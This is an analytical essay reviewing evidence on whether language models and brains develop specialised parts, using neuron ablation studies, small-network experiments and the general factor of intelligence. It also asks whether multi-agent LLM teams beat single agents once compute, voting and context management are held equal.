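Many language models have no router or experts, so any division of labour inside them has to come from training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a division between language and three kinds of reasoning, partly by disabling neurons. They concluded that these abilities depend on largely different neurons in the models, much as they depend on different regions in the human brain.

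### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues chose four domains that neuroscientists link to separate brain networks. Eight of their 46 tasks test language, mainly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an iron chain floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. All of them did well in every domain.

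A neuron in these models is a unit that outputs a single number, its activation. To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers used a method called attribution patching:

1. Write two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129.
2. Run the model on both versions and record each neuron's activation just before the answer.
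3. Calculate how much the model's preference for the first answer over the second would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly.
4. Multiply this sensitivity by the difference between the neuron's two activations.
5. Add up the results for all the pairs in the task, and keep the neurons with the highest totals.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.9 on the first version and 0.2 on the second, and a sensitivity of 2. Its score is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which estimates how far the preference for the right answer would fall if its activation changed from 0.9 to 0.2. A neuron scores zero if it doesn't respond to the changed detail, or if the answer doesn't depend on the neuron. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only roughly true, but it lets a computer score over a million neurons at once.

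The researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. A program that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone came close to the researchers' own four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

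Overlap doesn't show that the neurons affect the model's answers, so the researchers also ran an ablation experiment. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a different task, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

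| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The result for social reasoning is weaker. Han and colleagues tested each difference by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times and counting how often chance produced a gap as large. Chance did this in 7.4 per cent of shuffles when they compared the effect of ablating social neurons on social tasks with the effect on other tasks, and in 14.6 per cent when they compared the effect on social tasks of ablating social neurons with that of ablating others. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. Two milder kinds of ablation did give clear differences for social reasoning, but in only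 one model and with losses of under two points.

### Could the test materials explain it?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so neurons that respond to words about objects or feelings could produce the same pattern without any reasoning. The researchers therefore ran the analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters that represents the meanings of words but can't solve most of the problems. It answered both versions correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs. In each reasoning domain it did so in under 10 per cent of the pairs, mostly because it gave both versions the same answer. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

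This shows that the materials don't produce the full pattern in every model. It is weaker evidence that the organisation accompanies the ability to reason, because the method identifies neurons that respond to the changed detail, and that detail had little effect on GPT-2. Repeating the analysis on one large model at several stages of training would be a better test.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures that ranged from shared vocabulary to the meaning of whole sentences. The best measure scored 0.39 for matching the four domains, half the score for neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain still shared extra neurons after the researchers accounted for prompt similarity. But the remaining effect was only about a third as large when they used the best measure of sentence meaning as when they used the other three, so similar meaning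 probably explains part of the pattern.

None of the four measures compares the answers. Most answers in the formal domain are numbers, while the answers to several of the social tasks are feelings. Since the neurons are examined just before the answer, some of the shared ones may help to produce a type of answer rather than a type of reasoning.

### What the top 0.1 per cent leaves out

The models look much less divided when the lists are longer. Overlap is 4.3 times as high within domains as across them for the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5 per cent (14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them).

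Expressed as shares of a list, these percentages mean that two tasks from the same domain have about 23 per cent of their neurons in common on the short lists, and two from different domains have 6 per cent. On the long lists, the shares are 25 and 19 per cent. Random lists of the longer length would share 5 per cent, so chance doesn't explain most of the sharing between domains. Even within a domain, about three quarters of a task's neurons are missing from a typical other task's list, which looks more like many partly overlapping sets of neurons than four self-contained components.

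The researchers reply that domain-specific neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking, which their figures support. But the top 0.1 per cent accounts for only part of the effect. In the one model where they tried several list lengths, disabling longer lists of neurons raised the loss from 18 to 43 points within a domain and from 2 to 17 points in other domains. The choice of replacement values also matters. Activations from the other version of the problem push the model towards a wrong answer. When the researchers used each neuron's average activation instead, the loss within the physical domain fell from 14.9 points to 1.8. The model could therefore do most of its physical reasoning without those neurons, although false signals from them could cause errors.

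The use of paired problems also hides neurons that respond equally to both problems in a pair. A neuron that signals "this is a subtraction", and so helps to pass the numbers to the right place, would have the same activation for 132 − 129 and 130 − 129, and its score would be zero. The method would therefore miss most of a general mechanism that read each problem and selected a way to solve it. The study is good evidence that models handle the details of different kinds of problem with partly different neurons, but it can't show how much general machinery those neurons depend on.

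### From two cases to a general principle

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity "may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems", because it appears in both brains and language models. They compare this to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, so biologists conclude that it is a good solution to a problem both faced.

The comparison depends on the two cases being independent. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains have this organisation and who write about mathematics, physical objects and other people's feelings in different ways. The models may have learned part of the division from that text. Results from the six models also agree closely, but all six are transformers trained mostly on human text, so their agreement adds little evidence about other kinds of system. A network that had learned a wide range of skills without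 human data would be a better comparison with the brain.

Even two independent cases of specialised parts would show only that training and evolution both tend to produce them. To show that intelligence requires them, researchers would have to search for systems with the same range of abilities but no specialised parts, and find none.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that saving energy can't be the only possible reason for specialisation. One theory holds that brains specialise to save energy, because using a separate set of neurons for each task leaves most of them inactive at any time. A transformer gains nothing from this, since training doesn't penalise it for having many active neurons.

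The paper's own explanation is that different kinds of reasoning can interfere with each other when they share neurons. Predicting the next word of a detective novel, for example, may require making deductions about the suspects, guessing a motive and judging whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons carried all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Learning creates a similar problem, because a change that improves one kind of reasoning can damage another that uses the same neurons.

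This fits the finding from work on superposition that overlapping features interfere when they occur together. It also suggests that abilities a model often needs at the same time should share fewer neurons than abilities it rarely combines, which can be tested. A model needs language alongside all the other abilities, and the language neurons did overlap least with those of other domains, at 1.0 per cent. But the language tasks also differed from the rest because they were mainly about grammar, which may be why the overlap was low.

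The six models show no clear trend in specialisation with size, though smaller models might be expected to specialise more if limited learners form their own specialists. The smallest model had 3.5 times as much overlap within domains as across them, the largest had 4.3 times as much, and one of the two 32-billion-parameter models had the highest ratio, 5.9. The models differ in too many other ways for this to be a proper test, which requires smaller networks that an experimenter can fully control.

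### When small networks divide their work

In 2019 neuroscientists trained networks of 256 neurons on 20 laboratory tasks at once, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. Groups of neurons came to serve particular processes, and several tasks shared the same group. One group served the tasks that required responding in the opposite direction to a signal, and disabling it mainly impaired performance on those tasks.

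The researchers then varied the networks' design. When the neurons' responses had no upper limit, more than 80 per cent of the networks formed more than five groups. When the responses had a maximum, about 80 per cent formed only two, the fewest that the analysis could report. Networks of both kinds learned all 20 tasks. This is direct evidence that the amount of specialisation does not depend on the tasks alone, since changing how the neurons respond had such a large effect.

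Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question about vision in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. According to *A tale of two lexica* (2023), a network trained to recognise faces did worse on objects than one trained on objects, which in turn did worse on faces. A network trained on both tasks formed largely separate systems for them. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages remained shared and only the final ones became specific to faces. A talk abstract on World Wide, a scientific seminar listing site, adds that networks trained on objects together with food or cars, for which the brain seems to have no special region, separated the tasks less.

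Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiments show that training reaches this solution without anyone building it in. Showing that it is the best solution would also require evidence that networks without the division do worse after the same training.

Finding neurons that respond mainly to faces is even weaker evidence. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes studies in which such neurons, and others that respond to the number of objects in a picture, appeared in untrained networks with random parameters. So random connections can be enough to make a neuron selective. Ablation provides better evidence because it tests whether a task depends on the neuron.

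The clearest experiments on limits are by Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London. They built networks from two modules, groups of neurons with many connections within each group and few between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module needed only to recognise its own digit and send the other module one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even. If separate wiring alone could produce specialists, it should have done so on this task.

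In the first version of their work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) used modules of 100 neurons, with 10,000 possible connections between them in each direction. One of their three measures of specialisation was how well each module could identify its own digit and the other digit. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when the modules had fewer than 100 of these connections. With about 1,800, the network was still highly modular by a standard measure of its wiring, but the modules showed little or no specialisation.

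Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, then varied the conditions and found that specialisation depended on several of them:

- The two digits had to be fairly independent. If they were often the same, recognising one already revealed much about the other, and the modules did not specialise.
- Specialisation was stronger when the modules were small or had few connections between them.
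- When both modules could see both digits, they specialised less, and mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits alone.

These results fit the idea that limits on each unit lead a learner to form specialists. But making the modules smaller also made the whole network smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of limiting each unit from the effect of limiting the whole network.

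Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation can change during a single task. Each module started out specialised in its own digit, but in networks with many connections this specialisation fell sharply as soon as the modules exchanged signals. A study that measures a network at only one moment, as Han and colleagues' did, could therefore find more or less specialisation than it would have found a few steps earlier.

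### Shared neurons with separate signals

A network can keep two functions apart without giving them separate neurons. Suppose signal A raises the activations of two neurons equally, while signal B raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The sum of the two activations then depends only on A, and the difference only on B. Disabling either neuron would damage both functions, but neither signal disturbs the other.

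Neuroscientists call such a combination of neurons a subspace. Recent work suggests that networks and brains reuse subspaces for related tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports on 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. The networks used largely the same subspaces for four of the tasks. They used a nearly separate one for the fifth, because its options came one after another and the networks had to remember the first.

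Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found something similar in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The same subspaces of neural activity carried relevant information in several tasks, and the monkeys' brains used them differently in each task.

These results suggest that parts specialise in a process, such as remembering an option, rather than in a whole subject. This helps a learner with limited capacity, because it can reuse a process for a new task instead of learning it again. The results also imply that counting specialised neurons can miss a division of labour that exists in the combined activity of neurons.

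### What brains show

Damage to part of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* cites this condition, known as face blindness or prosopagnosia, as evidence against a general system for recognising images. The essay also mentions an extremely rare condition in which people can recognise faces but not objects. If faces were simply harder to recognise than objects, that could explain the first condition but not the second.

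Opposite deficits still don't require two completely separate systems. Suppose recognising faces uses processes A and B, and recognising objects uses B and C. Damage to A then affects only faces, and damage to C affects only objects, even though both abilities use B. Béna and Goodman also cite work showing that studies of single injuries can mislead, even when they find opposite deficits. Face blindness is therefore good evidence that recognising faces depends on something that recognising objects doesn't, but not that the two abilities share nothing.

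Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the visual system, has mechanisms dedicated to particular categories or processes all objects in the same way. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) describes this as a central debate.

Brains also have reasons to specialise that don't apply to most computer programs. Neural activity uses roughly 20 per cent of the human body's energy, according to Han and colleagues. Connections take up space and energy too, and Béna and Goodman cite evidence that the brain keeps their total length close to the minimum, apart from some long-distance links that need more of both. *Network architectures supporting learnability* (2020) describes work in which systems evolved groups within groups when they had to keep their wiring short. Some of the brain's divisions may therefore exist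 because connecting neighbouring neurons takes less space and energy, which is not a reason to organise an AI the same way.

Some of the evidence that brain regions can change their function comes from people born blind, whose visual cortex takes on other work, such as processing braille and spoken words. More evidence comes from children with severe epilepsy, who sometimes have one hemisphere surgically removed. Han and colleagues cite research showing that these patients can develop close to normal cognitive abilities with the remaining hemisphere.

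These cases count against the view that each region can perform only the function it was built for. They are less of a problem for specialisation itself, because a blind person's visual cortex still does particular kinds of work, and a remaining hemisphere may still divide its functions internally. They fit best with a learner that forms specialised parts according to its input and has enough spare capacity to rearrange them early on. That flexibility seems to decline with age, since adults who lose the ability to recognise faces generally don't regain it by using their object recognition instead.

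Learning from experience is probably only part of the explanation. Han and colleagues point out that almost every typical brain has the same broad organisation. Similar experience could account for some of this, but people also inherit similar connections from the eyes, ears and other senses to the cortex. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, wants engineers to copy the cortex's specialised areas as built-in modules. However, the cases of blindness and surgery suggest that learning, rather than evolution, sets many of the boundaries between those areas.

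### The general factor

The best-known evidence for a single mechanism in human intelligence comes from test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later research found the same pattern across almost every kind of mental test. Psychologists summarise each person's results on a varied set of tests with one number, called the general factor or g, chosen to capture as much of the variation in scores as possible. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of that variation.

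It is tempting to conclude that g measures the strength of one central process. But overlapping components can produce the same correlations, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman from 1916. Suppose people differ in four unrelated abilities, A, B, C and D, which vary equally from person to person. Each of four tests adds up three of them:

| Test | Abilities it uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
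| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, C, D |
| 4 | B, C, D |

Any two tests share two of their three abilities, so their scores correlate at 2/3. A single factor then accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in all four tests, which is more than g accounts for in real data. However, no ability contributes to all four tests, so the factor doesn't correspond to any one part of the mind.

Correlations can also arise between abilities that start out with nothing in common, if each helps the other to grow. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this in 2006 as an explanation of g. For example, reading teaches people new words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose a child's final level in each skill is what the child would have reached in that skill alone plus half the level of the other skill:

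reading = a + ½ × vocabulary

vocabulary = b + ½ × reading

A child with a = 3 and b = 3 reaches 6 in both reading and vocabulary. A child with a = 6 and b = 3 reaches 10 in reading and 8 in vocabulary, so extra talent for only reading also raises vocabulary by 2. If a and b are unrelated and vary equally across children, the final reading and vocabulary scores have a correlation of 0.8.

Experiments might separate these explanations, which is hard to do with more test scores of the same kind. If one central process is responsible, damaging it should lower scores on every test. In the example with overlapping abilities, damage to A would lower scores on three tests but not the fourth. If skills help one another to grow, teaching a child vocabulary should improve reading later, but damage to one skill in an adult need not immediately affect the other.

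The general factor (g) also describes differences between people, not how one mind works. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, but each person's mind would work as before.

AI benchmark scores show a similar pattern. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that scores on a dozen tests were positively correlated across several hundred language models, and they also found a general factor. A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tests researchers include.

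The general factor in AI also has a simpler explanation. Models differ enormously in size, training data and computation, and a company that spends more on a model usually improves most of its abilities at once. Suppose a network did arithmetic with one half of its neurons and French with the other, and nothing passed between them. Larger versions would be better at both, so the two scores would be strongly correlated across models even though the abilities shared no mechanism. Comparing models trained with the same amount of computation would remove much of this effect, and any remaining correlation would be better evidence of what the abilities share.

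## One system or several at the same compute

Developers can test whether several parts work better than one without building anything like Goertzel's six memories. They can run several copies of a language model on one task and let the copies exchange messages. Each copy, with its instructions and tools, is an agent, and together the agents form a multi-agent system. Replacing one agent with five requires no training. But five agents that each respond three times make 15 calls to the model, so comparing them with a single call mixes the effect of using several agents with the effect of more computation.

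### What an experimenter can hold equal

A single agent can also use more computation, either by thinking for longer before it answers or by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Both methods often raise accuracy, so a team that beats one quick answer may do so only because it used more computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six quantities that an experimenter can measure: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No comparison can hold all six equal. Agents working in parallel may finish sooner than a single agent but cost more. Matching only thinking tokens leaves out the tokens that agents use to read one another's messages.

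Reading can be a large part of the total. Suppose three agents receive a 400-token question and each writes a 100-token answer, which takes 500 tokens per agent and 1,500 in all. In a second round each agent reads the question again, along with the other two answers, and writes a new one. That takes 700 tokens per agent, or 2,100. The whole discussion uses 3,600 tokens, enough for 7.2 independent answers of 500 tokens each. A fair opponent is therefore a vote over seven or eight answers, not three. In general, K agents talking for T rounds use as many tokens as

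KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the share of tokens in one attempt that the model writes itself, here 0.2. For five agents and three rounds, this comes to 23 answers.

An experimenter doesn't always need to give a single agent and a team exactly the same number of tokens. If the single agent uses fewer tokens and does at least as well, the team had no advantage at that budget. To show that the team is better, the experimenter must give the single agent at least as many tokens as the team used.

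### Which tasks suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and work at a computer's command line. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts, tools and computational budget for five kinds of organisation:

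- One agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system combines their results.
- Agents in a centralised team report to a coordinator.
- Agents in a decentralised team talk directly to one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets its members talk.

The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Organisation | Change relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
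| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8 per cent would raise a success rate of 30 per cent to about 54 per cent, and a loss of 70 per cent would lower it to 9 per cent.

Financial analysis often divides into parts that agents can work on separately, such as one company's sales and another's debts. In planning, each step depends on the ones before, so an agent that knows only a summary of the plan can easily break it. Splitting a fixed budget among several agents also leaves each one fewer tokens to think with. Kim and colleagues found that this hurt most on tasks with many tools, such as office work that used 16. They also found that errors grew 17.2-fold when nobody reviewed the agents' work, but 4.4-fold in centralised teams, where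 a coordinator could catch some before combining the results.

They also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's performance from factors including the model's capability, the growth of errors and the amount of communication. On data kept out of the fitting, it accounted for a modest 37 per cent of the variation in performance. It was better at choosing between organisations, picking the best one for 87 per cent of the configurations not used in the fitting. That figure is impressive only if a simpler rule, such as "never use a team for planning", would have been right much less often.

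Their most quoted result, which may be less secure, is that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues explain that a strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. But the strong agents also differed from the weak ones in model or task. The software and command-line comparisons used only 20 tasks for each model, so a single task changed the score by five percentage points. An agent that got lucky on those 20 would seem both strong and hard to improve on, so chance could produce part of the pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a break near 45 per cent in results from several studies and did not find one.

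### Equal thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with teams given the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. Each question requires several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, the director's birthplace, and the river that runs through it. The paper tests four models and five kinds of team. In the sequential team, which most resembles a single agent, a planner divides the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. The other teams work on subtasks in parallel, take roles such as sceptic and fact-finder, debate in pairs, or have a judge choose between independent answers.

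With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 per cent of questions correctly on average. Debate reached 38.0 per cent, the sequential team 37.6 and the team with roles 36.5. With only 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0, but Tran and Kiela discount that budget because it is too small for either system to produce useful reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the debate and sequential results and found that this average was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points below the single agent's score at budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

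One exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one of the two question sets, with 500 tokens, its debating and sequential teams both scored 66.0 per cent, against 60.0 for the single agent. The budget was also least reliable for Gemini. A single Gemini agent showed much less reasoning than its budget allowed, while a team showed more because it made several calls, so the same limit did not ensure the same amount of thinking. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, its score fell from 60.0 to 45.0 per cent on the first set but rose from 39.1 to 42.3 on the other.

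Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do better. A team would produce its messages from material that the single agent can read in full, so the messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. If some rule finds the right answer from the messages, the single agent could write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule. The lowest possible error rate from the full material is therefore never higher than the lowest possible error rate from the messages alone.

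This proof compares only the best that anyone could do with each set of information, and a model with limited compute may not come close to that, just as nobody has time to work out a very distant digit of pi from its definition. The proof also assumes that the agent uses its whole context perfectly, but real models overlook facts in long texts and are distracted by irrelevant material. If the agent in effect reads only a damaged copy of C, the proof no longer guarantees that it can match a team whose messages preserve the important parts. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams become competitive as a single agent's use of its context gets worse.

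### Discussion against extra answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tries to separate three things a team adds: more answers, more thinking, and communication. Only communication requires several agents. One experiment in his review, by Choi and colleagues in 2025, allows an unusually clean separation because the debate starts with five independent answers that an experimenter can also count as votes.

| Method | Average accuracy |
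|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Vote over five independent answers | 74.7% |
| The same five agents after a debate | 71.5% |

Debate lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average compared with a vote taken beforehand, and it used more tokens. Accuracy after debate was 4.5 points higher than with a single answer, but the vote would have raised it by 7.6 points. Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations of model and test, tied in one and lost in seven. The typical loss was smaller than the average, about half of which came from a single arithmetic test where accuracy fell from 99 to 76 per cent.

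His review covers 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that could vote over several answers or had a matching budget, and they failed to beat them in 74 per cent of comparisons. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single agent giving one answer, 53 no longer favoured the team when the agent could vote over several. These results describe the nine studies, not the whole field. One study accounts for 180 of the configurations, and six of the nine were designed to question claims about teams. In the one study where teams did better at roughly comparable compute, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and a method in which models combine several draft answers beat voting by 2.7.

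Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. A single answer was correct 40.8 per cent of the time. A vote over 16 answers reached 58.1 per cent with about 14,000 tokens per question, and a five-agent debate reached 56.7 per cent with about 19,600. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, so the debate used more tokens for no clear gain. Debate also made unanimous errors more common. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five agents that did not communicate.

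When all the agents read the same question, they have no new evidence to give each other. There is more reason to use a team when each member knows something different. In another of his tests, five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. Every agent saw the same four clues, which favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of six private clues that together favoured the right one. Because the shared clues misled everyone, voting without discussion was right only 1 per cent of the time, using about as many tokens as debate. Debate raised this to 18 per cent, but random guessing would have scored 25. All five agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6 per cent of cases. A single agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5 per cent of the time, with 777 tokens instead of 23,604.

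A larger model might do better, but a study of 15 models that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites found a similar gap. Groups scored 30.1 per cent when the information was divided among their members, while single agents with all of it scored 80.7 per cent. Dividing the evidence is a handicap if one agent can read everything. A team has an advantage only when there is too much evidence for one agent to read or use well.

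This helps to reconcile the results of Kim and colleagues with those of Tran and Kiela. Tran and Kiela gave every team a question that one agent could easily read, and counted every token of reasoning. Kim and colleagues used tasks in which agents gather new material with tools, so agents working on different parts can learn different things, and they matched the number of steps instead of thinking tokens. A team could therefore gain on financial analysis in one study and gain nothing on chains of facts in the other without contradiction. No study varied the tasks and the budgets separately, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from each.

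The average in PACE does not settle the question either, because it includes only the software and command-line results from Kim and colleagues and leaves out the financial tasks, on which their teams gained most.

### When scaling out beats scaling up

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) offers a theory of when many weak agents beat one strong agent with the same budget on questions with two possible answers. An agent's bias, μ, measures how far it is above chance, so its accuracy is (1 + μ)/2. An agent with a bias of 0.1 is right 55 per cent of the time. A single agent's bias is proportional to the number of tokens it is given, raised to the power β.

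The team is a tree. The agents at the bottom answer in groups of b, each group takes a majority vote, and the winning answers go into another round of voting, and so on up to the top. Two things weaken the result. Messages lose some of the signal, so only a share γ of the bias survives each one. And the agents tend to make the same mistakes, which the theory represents as a probability ρ that a whole group votes as if it were one agent. For small biases, each layer of voting multiplies the bias by

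α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g),

where g is the gain from a majority vote among independent agents, 1.875 for groups of five.

If α is 1 or less, every layer loses at least as much as it gains, and a tall enough tree does no better than a coin toss. If α is above 1, accuracy grows with each layer until it reaches a ceiling. Multiplying the number of agents by b adds one layer, so the bias grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power s = log α / log b. Before accuracy reaches the ceiling, the tree can beat a single agent with the same budget only if s is greater than β.

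For example, take 25 agents in five groups of five and a total of 10,000 tokens. There are 30 messages, 25 from the agents and five from the groups. If each is 50 tokens long and someone has to write it and someone else to read it, the messages take 3,000 tokens. That leaves 280 for each agent. Let each agent have a bias of 0.1, let γ be 0.9 and let ρ be 0.2. Then

α = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.875) = 1.53, and s = log 1.53 / log 5 = 0.26.

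After two layers the team's bias is about 0.23, which gives an accuracy of 61.5 per cent. A single agent that spends all 10,000 tokens has 35.7 times as many as each of the 25 agents. If β is 0.2, the single agent's bias doubles to 0.20 and its accuracy is 60.2 per cent, so the team wins narrowly. If β is 0.3, its bias is 0.29 and its accuracy is 64.6 per cent, so the single agent wins. The team loses even when β is 0.2 if its members share more mistakes. With ρ at 0.5, s falls to 0.16 and the team's accuracy falls to 58.3 per cent. If the messages preserve only half of the signal, α is 0.85 and discussion makes the team less accurate.

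In this example, a team with a single vote counter would do better than the tree. The counter could read all 25 messages, 1,250 tokens in all, and by the same formulas would be right about 65 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that gathering all the messages in one place is never worse unless something prevents it. In their theory the obstacle is the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, so a hierarchy is worth considering only when the messages no longer fit. They also prove that s can never exceed ½ for voting trees of this kind, so a team cannot gain in this way on any task where β is ½ or more.

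According to the theory, copies of one model make a weak team because they share many mistakes. But Liu and colleagues tested it only in simulations that follow its assumptions, and did not measure β, γ and ρ for real agents. The theory also describes agents that all try to answer the same question. It accounts only indirectly, through the values of its parameters, for a team that divides financial analysis into parts.

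### Records, and the value of managing context

Benchmark records may look like simpler evidence about combined systems, two of which took the lead on a test and were later overtaken. In early 2026 a system that developer Johan Land built around existing models led ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, until Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook it in February. Google's multi-agent AI co-mathematician set a record that spring on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had passed it with 97.6 per cent, a score QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

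In both cases a newer model soon outdid a system that people had built from older models, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. But neither comparison is at equal compute, and the newer models benefited from later training. The test sets also differ, because Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42 per cent of its problems in June 2026. Astra's score is for 43 problems in the corrected set, so earlier scores are not directly comparable. Deep Think is also not clearly a single process, since it follows several lines of reasoning in parallel.

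Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation published two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies.

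The 37-point gap supports Tran and Kiela's emphasis on how well an agent uses its context. It is also some of the better evidence for a designed component. Managing context means deciding what to keep in a limited memory, and Goertzel and LeCun assign that function to a separate part. However, a harness can change how much computation a model uses as well as what it remembers, so this is not a comparison at equal compute.

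### Pairing a model with something different

Most of the teams in these studies are poor tests of the case for designed components because they are made of copies of one model. Goertzel's cognitive synergy depends on processes that get stuck on different problems, and five copies tend to get stuck on the same ones. Labelling the copies "sceptic" and "solver" changes their instructions but not how they work. The results are evidence against conversation between copies, but not against every system with several parts.

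Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined answers from two different language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They made noticeably different mistakes, but the mixed vote was only 0.3 points more accurate than a vote within one model. Both are still networks that predict text and learned mostly from similar material. Different mistakes are also not enough if one model is often wrong when the other is right, because a vote can't determine which answer is right.

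A part that can check answers solves that problem. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability 0.2 and a right agent becomes wrong with probability 0.25. Accuracy moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.25), or 44 per cent, wherever it started, so discussion lowers the accuracy of any team that begins above that level. If a checker accepts every correct change but only a tenth of the wrong ones, the chance of a right agent becoming wrong falls to 0.025, and accuracy moves towards 0.2 / 0.225, or 89 per cent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that something like this might explain the 45 per cent ceiling, but he chose his numbers to fit the ceiling and has no measurements from the agents involved.

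*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose parts really differ. It writes programs and proves that they meet their specifications. A language model writes the program and its loop invariants, which are statements that must stay true each time the program repeats a loop. Other software works out what has to be proved. CVC5, an automatic solver for logic and arithmetic, then tries to prove each item. If CVC5 fails on an item, the language model writes a proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, and uses Lean's error messages to correct it.

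The work is divided according to what each part does well. CVC5 handles routine items quickly but gives little explanation when it fails. The model can invent an invariant or a proof that no fixed procedure would find, but it is often wrong. Lean doesn't invent proofs, but it can reject bad ones. In one example, a program that sums the fourth powers of odd numbers, the remaining work included an algebraic identity that took 82 lines to prove. This is close to what Goertzel describes, because the system detects that one process is stuck and passes the unfinished work to another.

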